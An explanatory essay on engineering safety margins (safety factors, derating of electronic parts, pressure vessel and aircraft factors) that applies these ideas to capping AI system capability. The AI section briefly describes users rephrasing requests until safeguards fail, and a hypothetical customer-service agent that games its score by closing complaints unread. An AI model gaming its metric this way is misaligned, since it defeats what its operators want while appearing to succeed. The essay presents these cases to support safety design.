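# Running AI systems below full capability as a safety margin

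## Safety margins, derating and holding an AI system back

A safety margin is the distance that engineers keep between the point at which they run a machine and the point at which they expect it to fail. With a margin, a crane lifts less than it could, a boiler makes less steam and a chip runs slower, but each fails less often, and in some fields engineers can say how much less often. AI developers, regulators and researchers have proposed similar limits for AI systems, and have adopted some of them. A developer might train a weaker model than it could, block some of the model's abilities, or restrict how long the model may work before a person checks the results. How much safety these limits add is far less clear, and it is reasonable to judge them by the method engineers use to work out how much a margin reduces failures.

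### Factor, margin, derating and failure mode

Suppose a bookshelf collapses under 120 kg, and its maker prints a limit of 60 kg on the box. Its factor of safety is 2, the load at which it fails divided by the largest load its maker means it to carry. Its safety margin is 60 kg, the difference between those two loads. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Design* writes the factor as R/S and the margin as R − S, where R is the resistance (the strength) and S is the load. Some margins only make sense as differences. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

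Derating a part means running it below its rated limit to lower its failure rate. An owner who puts only 30 kg of books on a shelf rated for more is derating the shelf. Derating is most systematic in electronics, where engineers have curves relating stress to failure for many kinds of part. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a reliability handbook, treats derating as a way to widen the gap between design strength and expected stress. It recommends derating as many components as possible, even where this adds some weight or bulk.

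A shelf has several failure modes: the board can snap, the screws can pull out of the plaster, or the wood can sag over the years until the books slide off. The safety factor of 2 on the box may refer only to snapping. Hansson notes that a safety factor typically protects against one particular mechanism, so a structure may need one factor for permanent bending and another for fatigue, the slow cracking caused by repeated loading. A shelf with a factor of 2 against snapping can have a factor of only 1.1 against the screws coming loose, in which case the screws will probably fail first.

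### Turning a margin into a probability

The 120 kg was an average. One board has a knot and breaks at 95 kg, while another holds 140 kg. The load is uncertain too, because few people weigh their books. TU Delft lists the conditions under which a plain safety factor is good enough: load and strength are precisely known, steady over time and easy to measure, the model behind the design is nearly perfect, and a failure would hardly matter. A bridge meets none of these conditions well. When load or strength varies significantly, there is some chance that the load will exceed the strength, even with a comfortable factor.

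To find that chance, engineers treat load and strength as two distributions on the same axis, with the load on the left and the strength on the right. Where the tails overlap, an unusually heavy load can meet an unusually weak shelf. The calculation subtracts load from strength. If both follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and vary independently, their difference follows a normal distribution too. Its mean is the difference of the two means. Its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the sum of the two variances. Failure is the event that this difference falls below zero, and the reliability index counts how many standard deviations lie between the average case and that point:

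reliability index = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(variance of strength + variance of load)

If mean strength is 100, mean load is 50, and each has a standard deviation of 10, the index is 50 ÷ √(100 + 100), or 3.54, and the normal distribution gives a chance of failure of about 1 in 5,000. If both standard deviations are 20 instead, the factor is still 2, because average strength is still twice average load, but the index drops to 1.77 and the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 26. To get back to 1 in 5,000 with that much scatter, the designer would need a mean strength of 150, a factor of 3. Alternatively, the designer could keep the strength the same and reduce the scatter by controlling the material more tightly or finding out more about the load.

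New information can change the estimate of a safety margin, as it did for one North Sea oil platform. *Risk and Reliability in Geotechnical Engineering* (Lacasse and Nadim, 1998) describes the most heavily loaded of the steel piles that hold the platform to the seabed. The 1975 design calculation gave this pile a factor of safety of 1.73. Engineers repeated the calculation in 1993 because the estimates of wave loads had changed, a ship had hit the structure, and the operators hoped to put more weight on the deck. The new factor was 1.39, below the 1.50 that the design rules required under extreme loads.

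By then, though, the engineers had better soil tests and almost two decades of wave records. The standard deviation had fallen from 25% to 15% of the mean for the strength of one important clay layer, and from 15% to 10% for the extreme load on the pile. Given a storm of the size expected once in a hundred years, the computed chance of failure was 0.8%, compared with 2.0% when the same method was applied to the information from 1975. So the safety factor for the same pile had fallen by a fifth, while its computed chance of failure had more than halved.

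Experienced engineers think the safety factor and the probability of failure can diverge much more than that. Lacasse, Nadim and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Assessment and Management for Geotechnical Design of Offshore Installations*, reproduce a chart that three practitioners built from more than 75 projects, including dams, slopes and retaining walls. It shows that a factor of 1.5 can correspond to a yearly chance of failure anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, depending on the uncertainties. Much of the chart is based on judgement, so the ends of the range are not very reliable, but the range spans five orders of magnitude and would still be wide if they were well off. Lacasse and colleagues warn against looking for a general conversion from factors to probabilities.

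### Should the probability replace the factor?

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure, which it describes as the only rational measure of safety. It reasons that strength divided by load is itself a random quantity, so any single value for the factor only roughly marks the middle of a distribution. Lacasse (2022), in a lecture on landslides, wants engineers to use both measures. She objects that codes require the same factor whether the ground is well or poorly understood, and that a slope that meets the required 1.5 then looks safe, as if nothing about it were uncertain.

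The best defence of the factor comes from Hansson and several co-authors, and it rests on what the probability calculation has to leave out. On the standard account in structural mechanics, as Hansson reports it, a safety factor has to make up for five things:

- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- material worse than the designer foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the thing fails
- ways of failing that nobody knows about
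- human error, for instance in the design

Statistics can describe how loads and materials vary, at least near the middle of the distribution, but failures happen in the tails, where there is little data. There are often too few test results to show which of several curves is right, and the choice of curve matters little near the average but a lot at the extremes. In the worked example, replacing the two normal curves with lognormal ones (skewed curves that never go below zero), while keeping the same means and the standard deviations of 10, raises the chance of failure from 1 in 5,000 to roughly 1 in 1,400.

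Bad theory, unknown mechanisms and human error are even harder to quantify, because no series of tests yields a frequency for them. Hansson finds it difficult to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is wrong. He imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, sinking is so unlikely that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life they would be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a mistake could be disastrous.

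This seems right about lifeboats, but it doesn't help decide how many to carry. An appeal to unknown dangers supports a safety factor of 4 as well as it supports a factor of 2. People have often chosen the number by convention. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes how Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed in 1954 that regulators set acceptable intakes of food additives by taking a dose that had not harmed laboratory animals and dividing it by 100. Regulators still use the figure widely, and now often explain it as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, times another 10 for the differences among people. How much risk the division removes depends on how harm varies with dose, and that relationship is always unknown at very low doses, so after seventy years of use no one can say exactly how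 much protection the factor of 100 provides.

Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), in *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, compared how toxicologists and structural engineers use safety factors and found no sign that the two professions had ever discussed the practice with each other. Both professions use a single number to cover natural variation and lack of knowledge. That number has to be limited, because unused reserve has drawbacks. Hansson's encyclopedia entry gives the example of a tree whose thick, strong stem helps it survive a storm, but which may lose the competition for light to taller, more slender neighbours.

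Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, conclude that safety factor rules are methods for making a decision when the data are incomplete, and that they do not define which decision is correct. A designer who meets the required factor has followed a sensible procedure, but the structure may still be unsafe. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that it should not. They find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging the effect of a given safety measure. In most applications, however, uncertainty keeps it from providing an objective probability of failure, and safety factors remain indispensable against dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability. Engineering practice seems consistent with this. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds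 that a probabilistic treatment should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but observes that engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it.

### Where an AI system can be held back

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust it further, using examples of good answers and rewards for output that people or automatic checks rate highly, so that it follows instructions and solves problems. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, including the conversation so far. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that works towards a goal through a series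 of actions, such as running code or sending messages, and uses the result of each action to choose the next.

The shelf calculation is awkward to apply to such a system. A shelf's load and strength are both measured in kilograms. For an AI system, the load might be the harm it could do when something goes wrong, and the strength might be what the surrounding people and safeguards can catch or absorb, but there is no agreed unit for subtracting one from the other. Test scores can rank models, but most have no natural zero, so "half as capable" has no settled meaning. A developer can therefore at best keep a margin, like the distance between two aircraft, rather than a factor.

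The calculation also assumed that load and strength vary independently. That assumption fails when someone who wants a dangerous answer keeps rephrasing the request until it works, because the load then falls where the safeguards are weakest. A model can also fail in several ways. It can be wrong, give a criminal real help, or pursue a goal its developer never intended, and a limit that works against one of these failures may do nothing about the others.

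A developer can impose a capability cap, a limit that keeps what a system is able or allowed to do below what the developer could achieve, in at least five places. The earliest is training. A developer can spend less computation on pretraining, cut post-training short, or release a small model and keep the large one in-house. This is the nearest AI equivalent of what Hansson calls inherently safe design, where the engineer removes a hazard instead of enclosing it, for example by building with fireproof materials rather than keeping flammable ones cool. If the model lacks an ability, a faulty filter cannot expose it. However, the model will be worse at nearly everything, and may well make more mistakes. Some developers' policies also leave a safety buffer between a model's measured ability and the level that calls for stronger safeguards, in case the tests underestimate that ability.

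A developer can instead build a strong model and release only some of its abilities. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, use a second program to screen the model's inputs and outputs, or remove a subject such as virology from the training documents. Ordinary users lose much less this way than they would with a weaker model. These measures protect only in the areas that somebody thought to list, so they do little against Hansson's unknown ways of failing.

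Context is easier to limit. An operator can end a conversation after a set number of turns or give the model only the documents a task needs. These limits help prevent failures that build up over a long exchange or depend on what the model has read, but they do little to prevent harm that a single short answer can cause.

An operator can limit an agent's actions by setting how many steps it takes before a person looks, which tools it can use, and whether it may spend money or delete files. Some of these limits are easy to measure in minutes, steps or dollars, and the operator can at least cap the direct loss from a bad run, for example by setting a $100 spending limit.

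The last place to leave a margin is in how hard the system optimises. Many AI systems score possible actions and take the one with the highest score. The score only approximates what people want, and a thorough search tends to find actions that score well but that people don't want. Suppose a company scores a customer-service agent by the number of complaints it closes. If the agent considers only a few ordinary plans, it will probably settle on answering complaints quickly, but if it searches every possible plan, it will find that it can close them all unread. A designer can limit the search, or have the agent pick from among the reasonably good plans instead of taking the top one, though the agent will then do somewhat worse when the score does match what people want.

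## Derating electronic parts

Derating became systematic in electronics because the equipment of the 1940s was so unreliable. *Reliability Factors for Ground Electronic Equipment* (Henney, Lopatin and Zimmer, 1956), a book written under an Air Force contract, collected figures on the problem. In 1949, about 70% of the US Navy's electronic equipment was reportedly not working properly. The Air Force could barely get 20 trouble-free hours from its bombers' electronics. A Defense Department group found that radar equipment had problems 84% of the time.

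Electronic equipment was unreliable partly because it had so many parts. Henney and colleagues repeat a calculation by Robert Lusser, a rocket engineer, for a device that needs all of its 100 parts to work. If each part has a 99% chance of working, the device has only about a 37% chance. If each part has a 99.9% chance, the device's chance rises to 90%. By 1953 the aiming equipment for anti-aircraft guns contained 20,000 electronic parts, so small improvements in each part made a large difference to the whole.

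In an early study for the Navy, the Vitro Corporation went through nearly 30,000 repair reports from 1949 and 1950 and found that parts were failing because designers had made them run close to their maximum rated power or voltage. Repair crews filed the reports voluntarily, and the reports covered perhaps 2 or 3% of all failures, so the study was a poor guide to failure rates, but it did identify overloading as a cause.

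The Defense Department responded by forming committees, including the Advisory Group on Reliability of Electronic Equipment (AGREE) in August 1952 (Bennett 1960). In its 1957 report, AGREE called for numerical reliability requirements and for tests to check that equipment met them. To meet a numerical requirement, designers had to estimate failure rates before they built anything. In November 1956, the electronics company RCA had published models for doing this, according to Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers. Those models were the forerunner of MIL-HDBK-217, the US military's handbook for predicting how often electronic parts fail. With the handbook, a designer could look up how a part's predicted failure rate changed with temperature and electrical stress, and so estimate how much a given amount of derating would lower it.

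### The limits in use

NASA's *EEE Parts Derating*, a short guide to recommended practice for electrical, electronic and electromechanical (EEE) parts, limits capacitors to 60% of their rated voltage and resistors to 60% of their rated power. It keeps a microcircuit's junction, the active region inside the chip, at or below 100 °C. It refers designers who need to calculate derating from a reliability target to MIL-HDBK-217. *EEE-INST-002* (Sahu, 2003) brought together the instructions of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center for choosing, testing and derating parts, and other NASA centres adopted them. *NASA-STD-8739.11 Tutorial* (Majewicz, 2025) describes an agency-wide standard that builds on Sahu's document and has four levels of assurance, so that cheaper missions can accept more risk.

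Europe's space agencies and industry write their standards jointly through a body called ECSS. Its derating standard (ECSS, 2021) limits connectors to 50% of their rated current and the outputs of logic chips to 80%. Chip junctions must stay below 110 °C, or 40 °C below the maker's maximum if that is lower. These limits can change when there is evidence. For example, a logic chip with a maximum of at least 150 °C may run at up to 125 °C if it has passed an approved test programme covering the length of the mission. The US Navy's limits vary with the surroundings instead. NAVSEA (2014), the command that buys and maintains its ships, allows the active channel of a sealed gallium arsenide chip to reach 150 °C in a protected environment but only 90 °C in a severe one.

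ECSS considers the benefits of derating proven and is now concerned about excessive derating, because oversized parts add weight, volume and cost to a spacecraft. It also forbids designers to use derating to justify treating a part as if it were of higher quality. It doesn't state how many failures any of its limits prevents. To work that out, an engineer needs a stress-failure relation, the measured curve of failure rate against stress.

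### Temperature and voltage

Derating moves the load further from the strength, which reduces the overlap between the two distributions described earlier, and it also slows ageing. ECSS lets designers exempt parts from derating if they work for less than a month, such as those that unfold a solar panel, as long as the parts stay within the maker's ratings. This makes sense if much of the benefit comes from slower ageing, because these parts have little time to age.

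Many ageing processes inside a chip depend on heat. Metal atoms drift along the wiring until it breaks, for example, or an insulating layer slowly deteriorates. Each step of such a process needs enough energy to get over a barrier, called the activation energy, and heat supplies it. The Arrhenius formula, which engineers borrowed from chemistry, gives the speed of the process:

rate = A × e^(−E/kT)

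Here E is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and A is a constant for the process in question. To compare two temperatures, divide one rate by the other, and A cancels:

slowing factor = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_cool − 1/T_hot)]

If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, cooling the junction from 125 °C (398 K) to 85 °C (358 K) gives an exponent of about 2.28, so the process runs about 9.8 times more slowly. This factor is sensitive to the activation energy. For the same cooling, it is only 2.7 at 0.3 eV but 26 at 1.0 eV.

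Engineers often model the effect of voltage with an inverse power law, in which a part's life is proportional to 1/Vⁿ. If n is 3, halving the voltage multiplies life by eight. Running a capacitor at NASA's limit of 60% of its rated voltage would multiply its life by 4.6 if n is 3, and by 13 if n is 5. When temperature and voltage drive the same process and act independently, their effects multiply, so a part run at half the voltage and 40 °C cooler would last nearly 80 times as long.

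Slowing a process tenfold does not always cut failures to a tenth, so the engineer also has to know how the failures are spread over time. A part might have a 16% chance of failing during a ten-year mission. If it fails at random, at a constant rate, a tenfold slowdown reduces that chance to a little under 2%. If it instead wears out after 12 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years, it again has a 16% chance of failing by year ten, but the same slowdown moves average wear-out to around 120 years, and practically no parts fail during the mission.

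### Where the constants come from

Waiting for good parts to fail takes far too long. The 1965 edition of MIL-HDBK-217 gave a failure rate of 0.4 per million hours for integrated circuits. At that rate, a tester would need to run about 2,850 chips for a year to see ten failures.

Testers therefore use accelerated life tests. They divide many identical parts into groups and run each group at a different temperature, always hotter than in normal use. They record the time by which half of each group has failed, and plot the logarithm of that time against 1/T. If the Arrhenius formula holds, the points fall on a straight line, and the slope gives the activation energy. For instance, if half the parts fail within 1,000 hours at 150 °C and half within 3,340 hours at 125 °C, the activation energy is 0.7 eV. Any two points lie on a straight line, so a careful tester uses at least three groups to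 check the formula. Repeating the procedure at several voltages, with logarithms on both axes, gives the exponent n.

The tester then extends the line down to the temperature of normal use, which magnifies small errors in the slope. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, 1,000 hours at 125 °C is equivalent to about 78,000 hours at 55 °C, or nearly nine years. At 0.6 eV, the same test is equivalent to only 42,000 hours. When engineers use this formula to convert the test life of non-volatile memory chips into flight time, ECSS requires an activation energy of 0.6 eV or lower. This is the cautious choice because a lower value predicts a smaller gain in life from running cool.

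A bigger assumption is that heat speeds up the same process that will make the part fail in service. Suppose that at 125 °C a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV causes 90% of the failures, and another with 0.3 eV causes the other 10%. A tester could easily overlook the second one. At 55 °C the first process has slowed 78-fold and the second only about sixfold, so the overlooked process now causes more than half of the failures, and the overall failure rate has fallen 37-fold instead of 78-fold. The tested parts must also resemble the ones that fly, which is less certain when a manufacturer changes its production line. AI systems have no agreed counterpart to temperature or voltage that a tester could raise to make rare failures happen sooner.

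### The dispute over MIL-HDBK-217

MIL-HDBK-217 took a different route from the accelerated test. Its compilers fitted curves to records of failures, mostly from equipment in service, and turned them into a base failure rate for each kind of part and a set of multipliers. For an ordinary transistor the formula is:

failure rate = base rate × temperature factor × power factor × voltage stress factor × quality factor × environment factor

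Peter, Das and Pecht (2015) set out the critics' case most fully in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to a US National Academies report on the reliability of defence systems. They object that the handbook assumes a constant failure rate, although real failure rates fall as defective parts drop out and rise as the rest wear out. The handbook accounts for steady temperature but not for repeated heating and cooling, which often does more damage. It also lagged behind the technology. When engineers extended the 1973 edition's model for memory chips to a newer 64K chip, it predicted an average of 13 seconds between failures.

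Handbook predictions of the time between failures have often been far off for real equipment. Peter and colleagues list 14 commercial and aviation products whose makers or users had compared the measured time with a prediction from MIL-HDBK-217 or a similar handbook. The measured time ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the predicted one, and 12 of the 14 products did better than predicted. In an Army survey of systems across the Defense Department, every system did worse than predicted, with the predicted time 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated one. Because the errors run in both directions, no single correction would fix them.

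A supporter of the handbook conceded in 1990 that it was not intended to predict reliability in the field and "does not do a very good job in an absolute sense". That leaves a more modest defence, that the handbook helps designers compare one design with another. A 1987 trial of nine manufacturers' versions of a military radio gives some idea of how well it does this:

| Manufacturer | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours between failures |
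|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

Peter and colleagues take these results as evidence that the handbook cannot rank competing products. This is slightly too harsh, because the two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But with only nine radios, this correlation could easily be chance, and a buyer who treated radios D and E as equally reliable would have been badly misled. The Army survey, which covered many more kinds of equipment, also found that the predictions could not be used to compare systems.

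Defenders of handbooks have tried to repair the method. Nicholls (2007), in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience*, presents a successor, 217Plus, which updates its predictions with data from tests and from equipment in use. Peter and colleagues reply that 217Plus still assumes constant failure rates for individual parts. They prefer physics of failure, in which engineers model each physical cause of failure separately. This is better science, but it needs detailed information about materials, construction and conditions of use, and they admit that it can be hard to combine many causes of failure into one figure for a complex system. Users like the older handbook because it is simple, and 80% of respondents to a Navy centre's 2008 survey still used it.

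The cover of the last edition of the Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991) carries a warning to use the handbook only for guidance and not to cite it as a requirement. Contracts had often cited it as one anyway. General Motors banned it in 1996, and a later Army regulation kept it out of the Army's invitations to bid.

None of this refutes derating, because a designer judging a voltage limit needs the ratio between the failure rates at two voltages, and an error in the base rate cancels out of that ratio. The ratio is still wrong if the curve leaves out an important cause of failure. Derating also protects only the parts. Peter and colleagues cite a 1998 survey in which faulty parts caused 22% of the failures in electronic systems, with design, manufacturing, software and management among the other causes. If derating cut part failures tenfold and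 changed nothing else, total failures in such a system would fall by only about 20%.

### When less stress makes failure more likely

Too little stress can make some parts less reliable, although the formulas for temperature and voltage imply that less is always better. A relay, for example, is a switch that opens and closes metal contacts. Thin films of oxide or dirt form on the contacts, and a reasonably large current helps break through them. With too little current, the contacts may touch without making a connection. ECSS therefore sets a minimum current as well as a maximum. A relay rated above 1 A and up to 5 A must carry more than 10 mA, and a relay rated above 5 A must carry more than 10% of its rated current.

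The two limits can leave only a narrow range of permitted currents. When a relay switches a motor and has no separate motor rating, ECSS allows it 20% of its rating for a simple resistive load, so a 10 A relay must carry more than 1 A but no more than 2 A. For a lamp filament the maximum is 10% of the resistive rating, so on a literal reading the 10 A relay can't be used at any current. A 5 A relay could carry anything from just over 10 mA to 0.5 A, so the smaller part is the right choice here.

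Quartz crystals, which keep time in electronic circuits, have a similar problem. ECSS limits the power driving a crystal to 25% of its rating, but lets the manufacturer's minimum override that limit, because a crystal with too little drive may not start vibrating. Capacitors made of metal-coated plastic film can also fail under low stress. When a weak spot in the film breaks down, a burst of current normally burns away the thin metal around it and isolates the fault. A circuit with low voltage and high resistance may not supply enough energy to do this, and NAVSEA advises that these capacitors are generally not meant for such circuits. A designer who uses a 100 V capacitor of this type on a weak 2 V signal for extra safety margin may get a short circuit that never clears.

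## Fixed safety factors for boilers and aircraft

Designers of boilers and aircraft usually start from a single factor of safety that a code or regulation sets, whereas an engineer derating a capacitor can look up a curve of failure rate against stress. In the United States, the factor for boilers and other pressure vessels fell from 5 to 4 around the Second World War and to 3.5 in 1999. The factor for aircraft has stayed at 1.5 since 1934, although engineers still disagree about what it is meant to cover.

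### Boilers and pressure vessels

On 27 April 1865, three of the four boilers on the steamship Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, an account by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), notes that nobody ever determined the cause, and that consistent rules and inspections for steam equipment hardly existed at the time. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports many other catastrophic explosions in the early years of pressure vessels. ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write standard specifications and published its first code in 1914. Volunteers with relevant expertise still write the code, according to ASME's history of it.

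The code's factor is the tensile strength of the steel (the stress at which a sample pulls apart) divided by the highest stress the designer may allow in normal use. In a thin-walled cylinder, the stress is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. If the steel has a tensile strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch (psi), a factor of 5 permits a stress of 11,000 psi. A vessel with a radius of 20 inches and a pressure of 275 psi then needs a wall 0.5 inches thick, before any allowance for corrosion or weak welds. With a factor of 4 the wall can be 0.4 inches thick, and with 3.5 it can be 0.35 inches, so lowering the factor from 5 to 3.5 saves 30% of the steel.

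In the foreword to the 1943 edition, ASME describes the margin as an allowance for deterioration in service. The committee adds that it prints proposed changes in the magazine *Mechanical Engineering* so that anyone interested can study them before it adopts them.

The oil industry moved to thinner walls first. In December 1931 the American Petroleum Institute and ASME formed a joint committee, whose separate code used a factor of 4 from 1934, according to a post in the engineers' forum thread *ASME VIII 1943 Sections U-68 and U-69*. ASME's main code kept the factor of 5 until the war, when its committee allowed 4 for vessels that met additional requirements. It did so mainly to save steel, though some boilers had also run successfully with a smaller factor in the 1930s. Similarly, in August 1942 the War Production Board asked for new pressure ratings for steel pipe flanges to conserve material,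 according to ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology*.

After the war the factor went back to 5, and in about 1950 the committee made 4 permanent. This history is poorly documented. In the forum thread *1946 ASME Sect 8*, a member called MIMFFS describes a 1947 vessel whose dimensions imply a factor of 4, although the 1946 code required 5. MIMFFS asked ASME about it, and an engineer there replied that the society had no code cases (the committee's formal rulings) from before the early 1970s.

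Presumably the wartime vessels had caused little trouble, and the committee took this as evidence that a safety factor of 4 was enough. If so, the evidence was weaker than it looked, because the margin was meant to allow for deterioration and the wartime vessels were less than ten years old. The oil industry's vessels were a better guide, since the oldest had been in use for about 16 years. Many of them have run without problems ever since, according to the forum post about that industry's code.

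The committee made the cut to 3.5 in more ordinary circumstances. The Hendrix Group's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000), a newsletter from an engineering firm, attributes the decision to half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding, inspection and the understanding of how steel fractures. The Welding Research Council had published two technical reports on the margin the year before, in its bulletin *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (1998). The committee did not change a separate factor of 1.5 on yield strength, the stress at which steel begins to stretch permanently. The cut therefore made no difference for steels that yield at less than 37.5% of their tensile strength, because the yield limit was already stricter for them.

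As with the North Sea pile, the argument for 3.5 is that a smaller factor can be just as safe when strength varies less. It applies only to vessels built with the better steel and welding. In 2007 the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board reaffirmed that owners of existing vessels could not use the new, higher stresses in their calculations. Owners could have benefited from using them. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, compared old and new rules for piping and found that combining the original equations with the newer stresses allowed more thinning of the wall in every case, so a corroded pipe would gain calculated margin without any change to the pipe itself.

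Accident records do not show whether either cut did any harm. *Pressure vessel safety* describes catastrophic failures as rare and credits the codes. But the codes also govern materials, welding and inspection, which improved while the walls got thinner. Isolating the effect of the factor would require comparing vessels that differed only in having factors of 5, 4 or 3.5. The old factors may have been larger than necessary, or better steel may have made up for the thinner walls.

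Designers can also use a smaller factor if they do more analysis. ASME (1969) explains that under the ordinary rules the factor has to cover high local stresses, such as those where a pipe joins the shell, because nobody calculates them. A designer who does calculate them can often save metal. These calculations became more practical in the early 1960s, when engineers began using computers to divide a structure into many small pieces and work out the stress in each one. In a talk to boiler inspectors, Jones (1989) connects this method with the nuclear code that ASME published in about 1964.

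Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a safety factor of 3 for nuclear components, which is lower than the factor for an ordinary pressure vessel. The notes describe this as counterintuitive, since a leak in a reactor is much more serious than a leak in an air tank. But the nuclear code also requires detailed analysis, material tests, manufacturing controls and inspections in service, so designers have less uncertainty to cover.

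### How aircraft got a factor of 1.5

In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine "to sustain about five times my weight". Such a factor would make a modern airliner far too heavy. The current US rule for large passenger aircraft, 14 CFR 25.303, sets the factor at 1.5 unless another rule specifies otherwise. Engineers work out the limit load, the largest load they expect in service, and multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load. The structure must carry the limit load without harmful permanent bending and the ultimate load without breaking.

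*Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a US Air Force report, traces the fixed safety factor for aircraft to around 1930. In the 1920s, regulations stated only the load at which an aircraft might break, as a multiple of its weight, and engineers assumed that pilots would reach about half that load. This implied a factor of 2, which the report describes as an opinion based on limited flight data. In 1924 the test pilot James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a fighter with a design load of 8.5 times its weight, and the instruments recorded a load of 7.8 times its weight, so the actual factor in that manoeuvre was 1.09.

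The US Army Air Corps first adopted a safety factor of 1.5 in 1930, and only for tails. Its engineers calculated the load a tail needed to keep the aircraft balanced, adjusted it for speed and added 50%. At about the same time, other engineers measured the loads on a PW-9 fighter during violent manoeuvres and found that the tail loads reached about two-thirds of the design loads. One group assumed that the factor should be 2 and concluded that the design loads were too low. A second group assumed 1.5 and concluded from the same measurements that they were about right.

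A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification, later recalled that pilots were using two-thirds or more of the ultimate load and nothing was happening to their aircraft. The Air Corps made a safety factor of 1.5 a general requirement in March 1934, and the civil rules adopted it the same year. Epstein called the factor an opinion about what was representative of flying in service. The opinion was reasonable, but an aircraft that survives two-thirds of its ultimate load shows only that the factor was large enough for that flight. Its survival is little evidence of how often worse gusts occur.

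The factor of 1.5 did not come from the properties of 24ST, an aluminium alloy that was then coming into use, although the alloy made it convenient. Some writers trace the factor to 24ST because the alloy's tensile strength is 1.5 times its yield strength, so a wing that just avoids permanent bending at the limit load will break at 1.5 times that load. Muller and Schmid reject this explanation because the Air Corps had already used 1.5 for tails, and because 17ST, the alloy in use at the time, would have given a factor of about 1.7. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a paper by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, adds a table of materials from early aircraft, with ratios from 1.25 for spruce in compression to 1.85 for one kind of aluminium sheet.

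### What the 50% is for

In 1939 the aluminium theory led the head of the structures branch at Wright Field, the Air Corps' engineering centre, to consider lowering the factor, because newer alloys had yield strengths closer to their tensile strengths. The branch dropped the idea after someone explained that the factor covered many uncertainties, including fatigue, inaccurate stress analysis and variations in the thickness of the metal. The factor might also help an aircraft hit by shellfire.

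Zipay and colleagues give a much shorter list. They say the factor covers loads above the limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, poor design, variable material or faulty manufacture, which need their own controls. Hansson's list, which includes bad material and imperfect theory, is closer to the 1939 explanation.

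If an analyst counts on the 50% to absorb an error in the calculations, and an airline counts on it to absorb a violent gust, they are relying on the same strength twice. AI developers could make the same mistake with a safety buffer. If the buffer is just wide enough to cover errors in testing, it cannot also cover the progress a model makes before the next test.

Zipay and colleagues use a simple model to show how the factor affects safety. Loads follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and every airframe has exactly the strength the rules require. If the limit load is three standard deviations from zero, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations, and the chance that a load exceeds it is 3.4 in a million. With a factor of 1.4, the chance is about 13 in a million. If the limit load is only two standard deviations from zero, the chance with a factor of 1.5 is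 1,350 in a million. The factor therefore cannot be judged apart from the limit load it multiplies. In this model, cutting the factor to 1.4 makes failure about four times as likely, but lowering the limit load from three standard deviations to two makes it about 400 times as likely.

Loads above the design limit occur, though rarely. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba in Japan, in turbulence that investigators judged considerably beyond its design limit. In 1985 a Boeing 747SP fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes after an engine failed, and reached as much as 5 g before the captain recovered control. *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, gives the limit for this class of aircraft as 2.5 g, so a safety factor of 1.5 nominally covers loads up to 3.75 g. The 747SP was presumably lighter than its design assumed or stronger than required.

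### Lower factors for missiles and spacecraft

In 1953 the US Navy proposed a missile safety factor of 1.5 where a failure could endanger people or the launching aircraft, and 1.0 everywhere else. The Air Force was already using 1.25. Muller and Schmid report that the joint committee "resolved" the dispute by taking the number out of its draft and letting each service fill in its own. The specification the two services published in 1959 used a factor of 1.25.

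Spacecraft commonly use a safety factor of 1.4. The current edition of NASA's standard is *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022). The 1.4 factor comes from an Air Force study of the booster for the X-20, a planned crewed spaceplane. The engineers chose it for that booster alone and paired it with a factor of 1.1 on yield. According to Zipay and colleagues, NASA's programmes adopted the 1.4 factor but used a yield factor of 1.0. To make up for the smaller margin, engineers updated the flight software on launch day to suit the winds, restricted manoeuvres during re-entry, and used flight measurements to check their models.

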